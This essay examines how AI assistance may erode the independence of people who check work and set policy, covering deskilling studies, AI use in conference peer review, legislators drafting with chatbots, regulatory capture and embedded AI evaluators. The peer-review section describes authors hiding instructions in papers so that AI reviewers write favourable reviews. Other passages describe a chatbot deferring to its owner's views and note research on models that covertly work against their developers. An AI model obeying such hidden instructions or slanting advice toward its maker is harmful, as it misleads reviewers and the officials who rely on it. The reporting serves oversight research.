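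A tool can also be worth some loss of skill. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues, 2026) compared US veterans' hospitals randomly chosen to receive AI with others that weren't. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where the AI was available and fell slightly elsewhere, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). An editorial published with the study warned that AI could hide trainees' lack of skill until the AI is removed.

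AI assistance can also teach. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* cites a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, and faster, than students in a well-taught class. The tutor's designers made sure students did the reasoning themselves. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who mainly asked for hints later did about as well as those who never had AI, though they too had chosen their own approach. But 61% of the people given AI said they mainly used it to get answers, and an official with a deadline has the same temptation.

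### What an AI overseer has to be able to do unaided

The existing studies bear only indirectly on the skills that an AI overseer would need for an unassisted check:

| Skill | Closest evidence | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading transcripts of what an AI system did | Colonoscopy, where the studies conflict; reading code, where Shen and Tamkin found their smallest gap | Transcripts can contain misleading explanations, which polyps don't |
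| Designing tests | Shen and Tamkin's questions on concepts; pilots' cognitive skills | Nobody in these studies had to think of what a test had left out |
| Spotting a bad argument | Liu and colleagues' reading experiment | Short exam passages are much easier than a company's case that its model is safe |

Test design may be the most serious skill to lose. In the hospital example, thinking to check the patients' ages takes knowledge of medicine and of how tests go wrong. Bainbridge thought people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it.

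None of these studies measured skill loss in people whose job is to check AI. Shen and Tamkin come closest, because they chose their quiz questions with supervising AI-written code in mind, but they measured how well people learned something new.

Routine records of AI use won't supply the missing evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that they mostly show people applying skills they already have, while experiments can measure learning but only on a small scale. Good assisted work isn't a reliable sign of skill either. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found that people's scores with AI on logic puzzles overestimated how well they would do after it was removed. Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers in *When the Scaffold Stays On* and similarly argues that two people with very different skills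 can produce the same AI-assisted work, and that contests where AI is banned help to distinguish them.

To measure deskilling, an agency would have to test its officials without AI before introducing an assistant, then retest them over several years alongside similar officials who didn't get one. It is probably too late to get this baseline for many AI evaluators, because they have used AI throughout their careers. Testing them without AI now could still measure their current skill, but not whether it has declined.

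## AI assistance in scientific peer review

In scientific peer review, unlike in the laboratory experiments, thousands of experts check real technical work, some with AI and some without. A journal or conference asks several researchers to judge a paper, and they normally write their first reviews separately so that one can find a problem another misses. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, cites a 1990 study in which two reviewers usually had no criticism in common. If reviewers now get their criticisms from the same AI, those criticisms should overlap more.

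Peer review is part of AI oversight because much of the research on AI safety goes through the big machine-learning conferences. Some of these publish their reviews, so outsiders can count the flaws each reviewer found. But they can't count the flaws that every reviewer missed, because nobody has a full list of a paper's real flaws.

### How much review text comes from AI

*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) gives an early estimate of the share of AI text in peer reviews. Language models use adjectives such as "commendable" and "meticulous" far more often than human reviewers do, so the researchers compared adjective frequencies in older human reviews, reviews they had generated with a language model, and new reviews from four conferences. This let them estimate the share of AI text in a whole collection without classifying individual reviews. On test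 mixtures with a known share, the error was below 2.4 percentage points. The estimates for 2023 and early 2024 ranged from 6.5% to 16.9% of review text, depending on the conference.

By late 2025 the figures were much higher. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, examined the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Emi's company, Pangram, sells AI detectors. Its detector classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. On reviews from 2022, it wrongly reported light editing about once in 1,000 and never mistook a human review for a fully generated one. (Liang and colleagues estimated a share of text and Emi a share of reviews, so the two figures don't give a growth rate.)

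In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The detector classed only 37% of reviews as human-written when a paper's reviewers could use AI, and 52% when they had all agreed not to.

AI-text detectors can't show whose judgment a review contains. At every journal and conference in the study, Gusev's detector, MELD, flagged no more than 0.4% of the reviews received before 2023. It flagged all 5,000 AI-generated reviews, but also 39.5% of human reviews that an AI had only polished. Polishing was the most common use of AI that ICML reviewers reported, so these prevalence figures are an upper bound on the share of reviews that lost their independence, and the true share is probably well below them.

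### Clearer reviews

The largest experiment on AI feedback for reviewers took place at ICLR 2025. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly chose about half of nearly 45,000 reviews to receive comments from an AI tool. The tool prompted reviewers to make vague criticisms specific, pointed to passages in the paper that might answer their questions and flagged unprofessional remarks. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Revisions added 80 words on average. Two AI researchers, who didn't know which version was which, preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs, though the sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions. Score changes and acceptance rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

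Thakkar and colleagues designed the tool not to suggest new ideas, so it could in principle make reviews clearer without making them more alike. But it is hard to help clarify a criticism without adding ideas to it. One reviewer had complained that a paper neglected visual tasks such as object detection. The AI then offered two sample questions for the paper's authors, and the reviewer pasted both into the review unchanged. The published results don't measure whether reviews of the same paper became more alike.

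The ICML experiment also found that allowing AI made reviews more polished but changed little else. The organisers took papers whose authors allowed AI-assisted reviewing and randomly moved a tenth of them to reviewers who had to work without AI. Where AI was allowed, reviews were about 7% longer, and the senior researchers who manage the process rated them slightly higher, perhaps partly because they were longer. Acceptance rates were 26.5% with AI allowed and 27.0% without.

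### Higher scores

An earlier study, *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), did find an effect on decisions. It compared pairs of similar ICLR papers in which only one had received an AI-assisted review, and estimated that such a review raised the chance of acceptance by 3.1 percentage points, and by 4.9 points for borderline papers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that the 2024 study also found that AI-assisted reviews scored a paper about 0.14 points higher than human reviews of the same paper.

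The two results are compatible. ICML randomised the rules on AI use, and many reviewers broke them. Among reviewers whom the organisers assigned at random, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews from 35% to only 48%. If using AI adds 0.14 points to a score, a 13-percentage-point difference in use would move the average score by about 0.02 points, well within the trial's margin of error of 0.07. The trial therefore gives a good idea of how a ban like ICML's affects scores, but it can't rule out that AI makes individual reviewers more generous.

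Emi also found higher scores in reviews with more AI text, and infers that reviewers had handed over their judgment, but lenient or hurried reviewers may just use AI more. Still, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that AI reviewers working alone also gave higher scores than humans did. A GPT model averaged 7.3 and a Claude model 6.1, while human reviewers averaged 4.3. The AI scores also correlated much more strongly with each other (0.49) than with human scores (0.15).

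### Whether reviewers still find different problems

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI systems, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the best AI's criticisms, 60% were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human reviewer had raised. But two AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3% for two humans, even though the models came from different companies. Adding one AI reviewer to a panel would therefore contribute a good deal, but adding a second would contribute much less.

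Real reviewers mix AI help with their own reading, so Gusev examined actual conference reviews. He used a language model to list each review's criticisms and match those about the same problem. He measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of problems they share divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027.

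Several details suggest that AI use is part of the reason. Pairs of reviews that the detector flagged overlapped 4.5 points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. Shared writing style explains little of this, because having an AI rewrite old human reviews raised their overlap by less than one point. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, Gusev found no comparable gap between those that scored highest on the detector and the rest.

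But overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of those reviewers may have used AI undetected. Workload could also explain the rise. ICLR submissions tripled to 60,000 in a year, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, a document from a theoretical computer science conference. Overstretched reviewers may all settle for the most obvious problems. Gusev doesn't claim to have shown causation. His measurement is also partly circular, since it uses AI to detect AI's influence. Measurements with three other models showed the same rise, but he acknowledges that the models could share an error.

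The harm so far looks modest. Although overlap nearly doubled, three reviewers together raised only 5% fewer distinct problems, down from 19.9 to 19.0. But these counts can't show whether more flaws now get past all three reviewers.

The convergence could reinforce itself if developers train AI reviewers on reviews that AI helped to write. In *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026), two rounds of such training made ratings cluster more closely and made reviews of the same paper more alike, though the experiment covered only one family of models. A system's design can help keep reviews varied. *ScholarPeer* (2026) describes a system of several AI agents that scored 0.31 on a measure of review diversity, compared with 0.43 for human committees and 0.02 or less for models trained to write reviews. The system's developers think repeated runs differ because each follows a different path through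 the literature. That would vary what the system finds, but all the runs would still share the underlying model's misconceptions.

### Instructions hidden in papers

Some authors have added text to their papers that people can't see but a language model can read, instructing it to write a favourable review. An author who wants to mislead three unaided reviewers has to deceive each of them, but one hidden instruction can mislead every reviewer who gives the paper to the same AI.

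Using a different company's model offers limited protection. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML's organisers tested their own harmless hidden instructions shortly before the 2026 submission deadline, and most leading models followed them more than 80% of the time. Hidden instructions don't affect a reviewer who reads the paper without using a model.

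Most conferences forbid authors from hiding instructions in papers, but authors can exploit a shared AI without doing so. Baumann and colleagues asked a language model to rewrite papers in response to an AI review, which raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points without improving the science. They call this "paper laundering". It breaks no current rule because conferences let authors use AI to improve their writing.

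### What conferences allow

| Conference | Reviewers' use of AI | Main safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2025 | Banned | The ban itself |
| ICLR 2026 | Allowed if disclosed | Reviewers answer for the content |
| ICML 2026, conservative policy | Banned | Hidden text that exposes violations |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Allowed for understanding papers and polishing reviews | No AI help with judging the paper |
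| STOC 2027 | Allowed with the authors' consent | Disclosure, and a video from the authors |

ICML had two policies on AI use in peer review in 2026 because researchers disagreed about it. For 29% of papers, authors insisted on reviewers who didn't use AI, and in return had to be willing to review without it themselves. The permissive policy is meant to let reviewers use AI to understand a paper but not to judge it. In ICML's example workflow, reviewers may ask an AI to explain the mathematics or find related work. They then write down the paper's strengths and weaknesses and their verdict without the AI, and return to it only to polish the text. Reviewers may not ask for a summary, which guards against the AI leaving out part of the paper, but it can still fail to mention important related work.

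To enforce the ban, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper telling any AI to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They checked every match by hand. The method caught 795 reviews, about 1.5% of those written under the ban, and ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of the reviewers responsible. The method could catch only reviewers who uploaded the paper to an AI and copied its answer. In an anonymous survey afterwards, which excluded those already caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Some blamed their workload, and others were unsure what was allowed.

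STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, has largely stopped separating permitted tools from forbidden ones. Under its 2027 rules, everyone may use AI, but STOC expects reviewers to evaluate the work themselves and describe in each review how they used AI. Submissions are public, so giving one to an AI doesn't breach confidentiality. Authors face stricter requirements. They may submit at most five papers each and must explain every paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear and present in person. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

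The video tests whether authors understand their results, which matters because AI lets people submit results they don't understand, but it doesn't keep the reviewers' judgments independent of each other. Disclosure could help if reviewers name the model they used, because the committee could then give less weight to three objections that all came from one AI. AI help is also safer in STOC's field than elsewhere, since a reviewer can often check an alleged gap in a proof without trusting the AI that found it.

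### What AI reviewers add

The practical case for AI review begins with the number of submissions. ICML received 6,538 in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. STOC had about 800 in each of its last two years, and its public list for 2027 has 1,665. Conferences growing this fast may not be able to recruit enough independent experts to review every paper.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial at the AAAI conference, another large AI meeting. The organisers gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews included no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. Generating them all took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in identifying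 technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and gave more attention to minor points. Among reviewers and committee members, 47% said the AI had raised concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught.

The team also used an AI to plant 783 errors in published papers, and the system found 64% of them. The team didn't give people the same test, but people may do poorly on it. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at another conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

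AI reviewers also read what people skip. They seem to focus on appendices, whereas the assistant in the earlier hospital example left out a crucial one. Gusev cites a 2026 study in which AI reviewers drew more than half of their criticisms from appendices, which ICML doesn't require its reviewers to read. In a sample of real ICLR reviews, the share of such criticisms rose from 11% to 28% in a year. This focus is valuable in one reviewer, but less so if the whole panel shares it.

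Consistency is a weaker argument for using AI reviewers, because they would agree more often than human reviewers partly by sharing the same errors. Human panels are erratic. When the NeurIPS conference sent some papers to two separate committees in 2014 and 2021, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other had accepted.

AAAI's design gets much of the benefit at a lower risk to independence, because decision-makers know which review came from the AI and can count it once. When three reviewers privately consult the same model, decision-makers see three separate opinions. Only 14% of AAAI's reviewers and committee members said the AI review had changed their view of a paper, but people are poor judges of how much an assistant has influenced them. A conference could measure this influence by withholding the AI review from a random half of its reviewers until they had submitted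 their own.

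## Legislators and officials who use AI when deciding AI policy

Researchers could measure AI's effect on peer review because some conferences publish their reviews. Legislatures keep no comparable record of how members and their staff reached a view on a bill, so most evidence about their use of AI comes from journalists' interviews. Decisions about AI policy are further complicated because the company that makes the assistant can save or lose a great deal of money depending on the outcome.

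### Bills drafted with chatbots

In the summer of 2026, Representative Anna Paulina Luna's office filed an amendment to the annual US defence bill with a summary that included the words "Claude responded". According to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, a staffer had copied a chatbot's answer into the public record. House rules allowed the use of AI, and Luna, unembarrassed, replied that most staff use it.

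That August, Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were also drafting bills with Claude and ChatGPT (summarised in Stan, 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). The drafts go to the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' proposals into legal text. Someone who had advised the office on AI told Politico that its lawyers spend longer repairing an AI draft than they would spend writing the bill themselves. Politico found no bill written entirely by AI that had been put to a vote.

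The claim about repair time is one anonymous person's estimate. The office was also already busy. It prepared 30,494 bills in the two-year Congress that ended in January 2025, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It has hired many more lawyers in recent years, but their average experience has fallen by 22%.

Some of the errors are small but change what a law does. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* gives the example of a definition of "state" that covers only the 50 states, which would exclude Washington, DC, and tribal nations from a federal programme. Similarly, a bill on AI that defined a "developer" as a company that trains a model could leave out companies that modify someone else's model.

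A good lawyer can catch a bad definition in a bill but may not be able to tell whether the bill does what its sponsor wants. Politico's sources said that staff who draft with AI don't have to learn the issue as deeply. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) contrasts this with the methods of Ward Hussey, who drafted most US tax law for much of the post-war period. Hussey questioned staff about their policy choices, the consequences and the alternatives before he wrote anything. A chatbot can turn one sentence into a bill without anyone discussing these points.

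The House tax committee moved away from Hussey's way of working before AI, though. In the mid-1990s, it began to demand legal text before its policy discussions. Congress cut committee staff around the same time, and outside groups supplied more of the proposals. TaxProf Blog suggests that staff could recover some of what Congress lost if they used AI for back-and-forth questioning instead of finished text. That would probably produce better bills, but the model would then influence which alternatives the staff considered.

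### How much judgment each task hands over

| Task | Reported example | What the AI can influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | A House aide writes amendments to spending bills with Copilot | Whom the law covers |
| Finding and summarising evidence | A senator asks Claude for energy figures during a hearing | Which facts the legislator knows |
| Listing options | A House subcommittee uses AI to suggest witnesses and questions | Whose objections get a hearing |
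| Recommending a decision | A House office builds a tool that suggests strategy for floor debates | What the legislator tries to achieve |

Senator Angus King, who questioned the energy secretary about cancelled renewable projects, told Bobic and Larreal (*Lawmakers on Capitol Hill Are Learning to Love AI*, 2026) that Claude is very useful for data but that "you have to be careful with it" when it offers analysis. The distinction is sensible, but the choice of which data to present can favour one conclusion even before any analysis.

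The strategy tool is the closest reported case to an AI recommending a vote. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a House hearing, Representative Keith Self's office built it to summarise new bills and suggest how to handle them on the House floor. Members can disagree with such advice, but if an AI proposes five witnesses for a hearing on AI safety and all five work for AI companies, the members may never learn whom else they could have invited.

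Most of the reported examples concern subjects other than AI, such as housing, energy and defence. They show that legislators and their staff habitually use AI, but there is much less evidence of how they use it on bills about AI.

### What the rules cover

In 2023 the Senate let staff use three chatbots, but only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In March 2026 it approved Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT for official Senate data, as FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* explains. 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot* reproduces the announcement, which lists drafting, summarising, briefing, research and analysis among Copilot's routine uses. The House also approves Claude, but the Senate does not, Aubrey Wilson of the non-profit POPVOX Foundation told Tews (2026), in *Can Congress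 Use AI?* (King's question was about energy capacity, so he may not have needed approval to ask Claude.)

Neither chamber has formally approved AI agents for internal use, nor has any other parliament, according to Keeping Pace, a newsletter that covers the foundation's work. This restriction may protect independence more than intended. The Senate's version of Copilot can't search internal drives or email on its own, so a staffer has to choose which of the office's documents it reads, whereas an agent could choose them itself.

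The other reported restrictions mostly protect data and reputations. The House forbids staff to give chatbots sensitive information or use them to make deepfakes, make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. The New York Times' *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that, under a 2024 House policy, staff generally may not use AI in major decision-making. But a staffer could take every idea in a bill from a chatbot and still obey the rule on finalising legislation by reading through the bill.

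Enforcement is also weak. Most of the staff who spoke to The Washington Post didn't know the rules, and nobody its reporters asked could name anyone either chamber had disciplined for breaking them. Neither chamber publishes its full policy or its list of approved tools, and POPVOX's *expenditure trend scan* warns that spending records don't fully show which tools are available.

### Ministers, agencies and a state senator

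Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, uses AI to research policy and write speeches and legislation. Legislators there have no full-time staff, so without AI she might have to do less research or rely more on text from lobbyists.

A British case comes closer to AI policy. In 2025, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for AI. Kyle had asked why small British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, and ChatGPT listed obstacles that included regulatory concerns. The answer may well have been accurate, but the question assumed that faster adoption was desirable, and a company that sells AI has no reason to train its model to challenge that assumption. Kyle's department said that ChatGPT did not replace advice from officials.

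Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said the same year that he often asked ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion, including on what others had done. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. The department regulates the safety of self-driving cars, and Google's parent company owns Waymo, which operates them.

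### When the adviser's maker has a stake

A chatbot's maker has an obvious interest in the chatbot's advice on whether AI companies should pay for the harm their models cause, but little to gain from its advice on fishing quotas. Stricter regulation can sometimes serve the maker's interests. A large developer might welcome an expensive licensing rule that keeps smaller competitors out, and a company that sells access to its models might support limits on models that anyone can download.

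A company could instruct its model to protect those interests, but the model could also become biased without being told to. Its training data may contain many of the company's policy papers, or staff worried about lawsuits may reward cautious answers about the company. The model could equally become biased against the company if training rewards it for seeming impartial.

The House's version of Copilot refuses to criticise parties or politicians, which shows that those who configure a chatbot can limit what it discusses with legislators. Users can see that refusal, but they would not see if a summary left out critics of the company that made the chatbot.

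A model can end up deferring to its owner. In July 2025, for example, users noticed that Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering contentious questions. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own and so looked for what the company or Musk had said. The company then changed the model's instructions.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2024) reports a broader test, in which models described controversial historical figures. How favourable the descriptions were differed between Western and non-Western models, and also between Western models from different companies. Either the training data or the companies' wishes could explain these differences. Anthropic's test of whether Claude favours its own model family, described earlier, found only a small bias, but Claude was grading transcripts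 rather than advising on policy.

This is thin evidence about AI policy, since none of it shows how a model assesses a bill that would cost its maker money. A direct test could use pairs of similar bills, one more costly to company A and the other to company B. Suppose each company's model rates its support for both bills out of ten:

| Model | Bill that costs A more | Bill that costs B more |
| --- | --- | --- |
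| A's model | 5 | 6 |
| B's model | 7 | 6 |

A's model gives the two bills 11 points in total and B's model gives them 13, which might only mean that one model is more sceptical of regulation in general. But each model also scores the bill that hurts its own maker one point lower than the other bill. If this pattern held across many pairs, it would be good evidence that models favour their makers.

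The test would miss any bias that all the companies' models share, such as a tendency not to support liability, so researchers would need to compare the models' answers with those of people working without AI. They should also ask the models open questions and count how often each one mentions an option such as liability, because a model could rate every bill fairly and still rarely suggest options its maker dislikes.

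### Many offices asking a few models

Even an unbiased model could narrow the range of policies that a legislature considers. Suppose there is an unusual but good way to regulate AI, and each of 40 offices has a 5% chance of thinking of it unaided. If the offices think independently, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them does.

Now suppose every office relies on one of three models for its ideas. Each model has a 20% chance of including the unusual option, and gives the same list to every office that asks. An office is now four times as likely to consider the option, but the chance that anyone in the legislature does falls to 49%. If half the offices also drew up their own lists, that chance would rise back to 82%.

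This is an inference from a simple model, not a finding about legislatures. Real offices already share party briefings and lobbyists, so their ideas are less independent than the example assumes. Conservative and progressive offices will also ask chatbots different questions and get different answers. Chatbots could even widen the debate by describing what other countries have tried, as Kristersson hoped.

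Studies of other kinds of work make the inference more plausible. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*, gave some writers story ideas from an AI. Readers rated these writers' stories more highly, but the stories were more alike. In the peer-review study of *Nature* papers, two AI reviewers had far more criticisms in common than two human reviewers did. Researchers could check whether bills on AI are becoming more alike, since legislatures publish them.

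### Legislators who don't use AI

Some critics have the opposite worry, that the people regulating AI use it too little to grasp the dangers or benefits of a technology that changes this fast. For *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who had never or rarely used AI, including senior members of important committees. One House Democrat said that anyone overseeing AI should use it regularly. Rob Flaherty, a Democratic strategist, said that understanding what AI can do is essential to deciding what to do about it. A Republican senator said that inexperience had contributed to a knee-jerk hostility to AI among some colleagues.

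Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and trusted his own judgment more than a chatbot's.

Pallone's comparison works for deciding whether to regulate AI at all, but less well for details such as how often to repeat a safety test when models change every few months. Kaine's case partly supports the critics, because the only AI he knew well was a tool that summarised email chains, often wrongly. Someone with that experience could badly underestimate current models.

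But using a chatbot every day teaches a legislator little about how companies train models or protect them from theft. Representative Don Beyer took a more demanding route by studying for a master's degree in machine learning. The critics' argument also supports becoming familiar with AI in general, which doesn't require asking a chatbot what to think about an AI bill. A senator could learn a lot about a model's strengths and mistakes by using it on a subject the senator already knows well.

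Legislators who avoid AI may still rely on it through their staff. Representative Cleo Fields doesn't use it, but his press secretary does, and several politicians told Otterbein and colleagues that people on their teams use it. A legislator can't tell from reading a staff memo whether a chatbot chose the evidence in it.

### What changes when lobbyists and staff already filter

Since long before chatbots, staff have decided which letters and reports a legislator sees, and lobbyists have supplied arguments and sometimes whole bills. A fair comparison is therefore between a legislator who uses AI and one who relies on staff and lobbyists without it.

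AI can make legislators more independent of lobbyists. Within minutes, a staffer can ask for the strongest objections to a company's proposal or check a claim about costs. When the Brennan Center published *Congress Must Keep Pace with AI* in 2024, lobbyists could already buy software advertised to find the parts of a 2,500-page defence bill that mattered to each client, but congressional staff had much less access to such tools.

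A staffer who meets an AI company's lobbyist about AI policy knows who is paying for the advice and can discount it. The same staffer may treat an answer from that company's chatbot as neutral research, especially if they asked in private and the chatbot has been useful on every other subject.

Lobbyists for opposing sides also have reason to expose each other's omissions. But if an advocacy group drafts a bill with a model, a congressional aide summarises it with the same model and an opposing group uses that model to look for weaknesses, all three could miss the same loophole. The lawyers at Legislative Counsel might then be the first people to read the bill closely without that model's help. They are exploring AI tools too, but one of their tools, which shows how a bill would change existing law, returns an error when it can't determine where a change belongs.

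## Regulators who depend on the industry's tools and expertise

A regulator usually can't do without the industry it regulates, because the companies hold most of the information about their products and employ many of the people who understand them. This dependence can weaken a regulator's judgment even if nobody at the agency uses AI, and AI tools made by the same companies can add to it.

### Capture without corruption

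Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competition. For example, the US board that licensed airlines had by then not approved a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Each protected company gains a lot from such a policy, while each passenger loses only a little, so the companies try harder to influence politicians.

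In Stigler's account, the politicians get votes and money in return. But an industry can also capture a regulator without offering anyone anything, if the regulator depends on it for:

- Information: Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes companies that gain influence over a rule by sending an agency more technical material than its staff or outside groups can process.
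- People: an agency may have to recruit from the industry, and its staff may hope to work there later.
- Framing: James Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) argues that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially.

AI assistants could strengthen the first and last of these. An agency with too much to read has a good reason to use an assistant, which then selects what the staff see. If the assistant comes from an AI company, its summaries may describe risks in the industry's terms, even if the staff have no contact with lobbyists.

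### What the US aviation regulator delegated to Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that a new aircraft is safe, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By the end of its work on the Boeing 737 MAX, it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general. In 2019, the FAA's acting head told senators that ending such delegation would take about 10,000 more employees.

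The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail much further, and key FAA staff did not learn how powerful it had become. A House committee's 2020 report also describes a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this test but did not report it.

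Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had the authority to ground the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

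Many of the failures involved a lack of organisational independence. The people who knew most worked for Boeing, and 39% of those who answered a company survey in 2016 reported undue pressure. But the National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were consistent with the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer who followed that guidance might have approved the design too.

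A 2020 law let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers but tightened the rules. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, and the FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf. The FAA must also review assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain critical work. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors.

### Who pays AI evaluators and what they may publish

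The United States has no equivalent of the FAA for advanced AI. Instead, companies choose their outside evaluators. To test unreleased models, the evaluators need the company's permission and access to its computers, records and staff. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators who would work inside it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise.

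The agreements that followed have very different terms:

| Evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Its conclusions, with some redactions |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when Anthropic announced the deal |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, except for computing and equipment | Findings on released models, with redactions |

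Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all the information relevant to safety, but evaluators with deep access can report on it instead. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive details. Two days before the announcement, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, because they feared for their trade secrets.

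Anthropic's agreement with the consulting firm Accenture on embedded evaluation raises more doubts about independence. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said pooled or government money would be better, but that neither source exists yet.

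On the day Anthropic announced that deal, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations, published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they evaluate. Accenture appears not to meet this condition.

Credit rating agencies had such a conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because the issuers of the mortgage securities they rated chose and paid them. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so one generous rating could mislead every bank that relied on it. A government would create a similar incentive for leniency if it made AI licences depend on a report from an evaluator the company chose.

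In November 2026, OpenAI named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as its first four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its six-week pilot in unusual detail. The non-profit takes no payment. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. Transluce may say publicly what access OpenAI refused, and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

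Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, has placed six people at OpenAI for four months. The terms of this arrangement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), don't allow OpenAI to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team rushed a test and no record shows it, readers of Apollo's findings may learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

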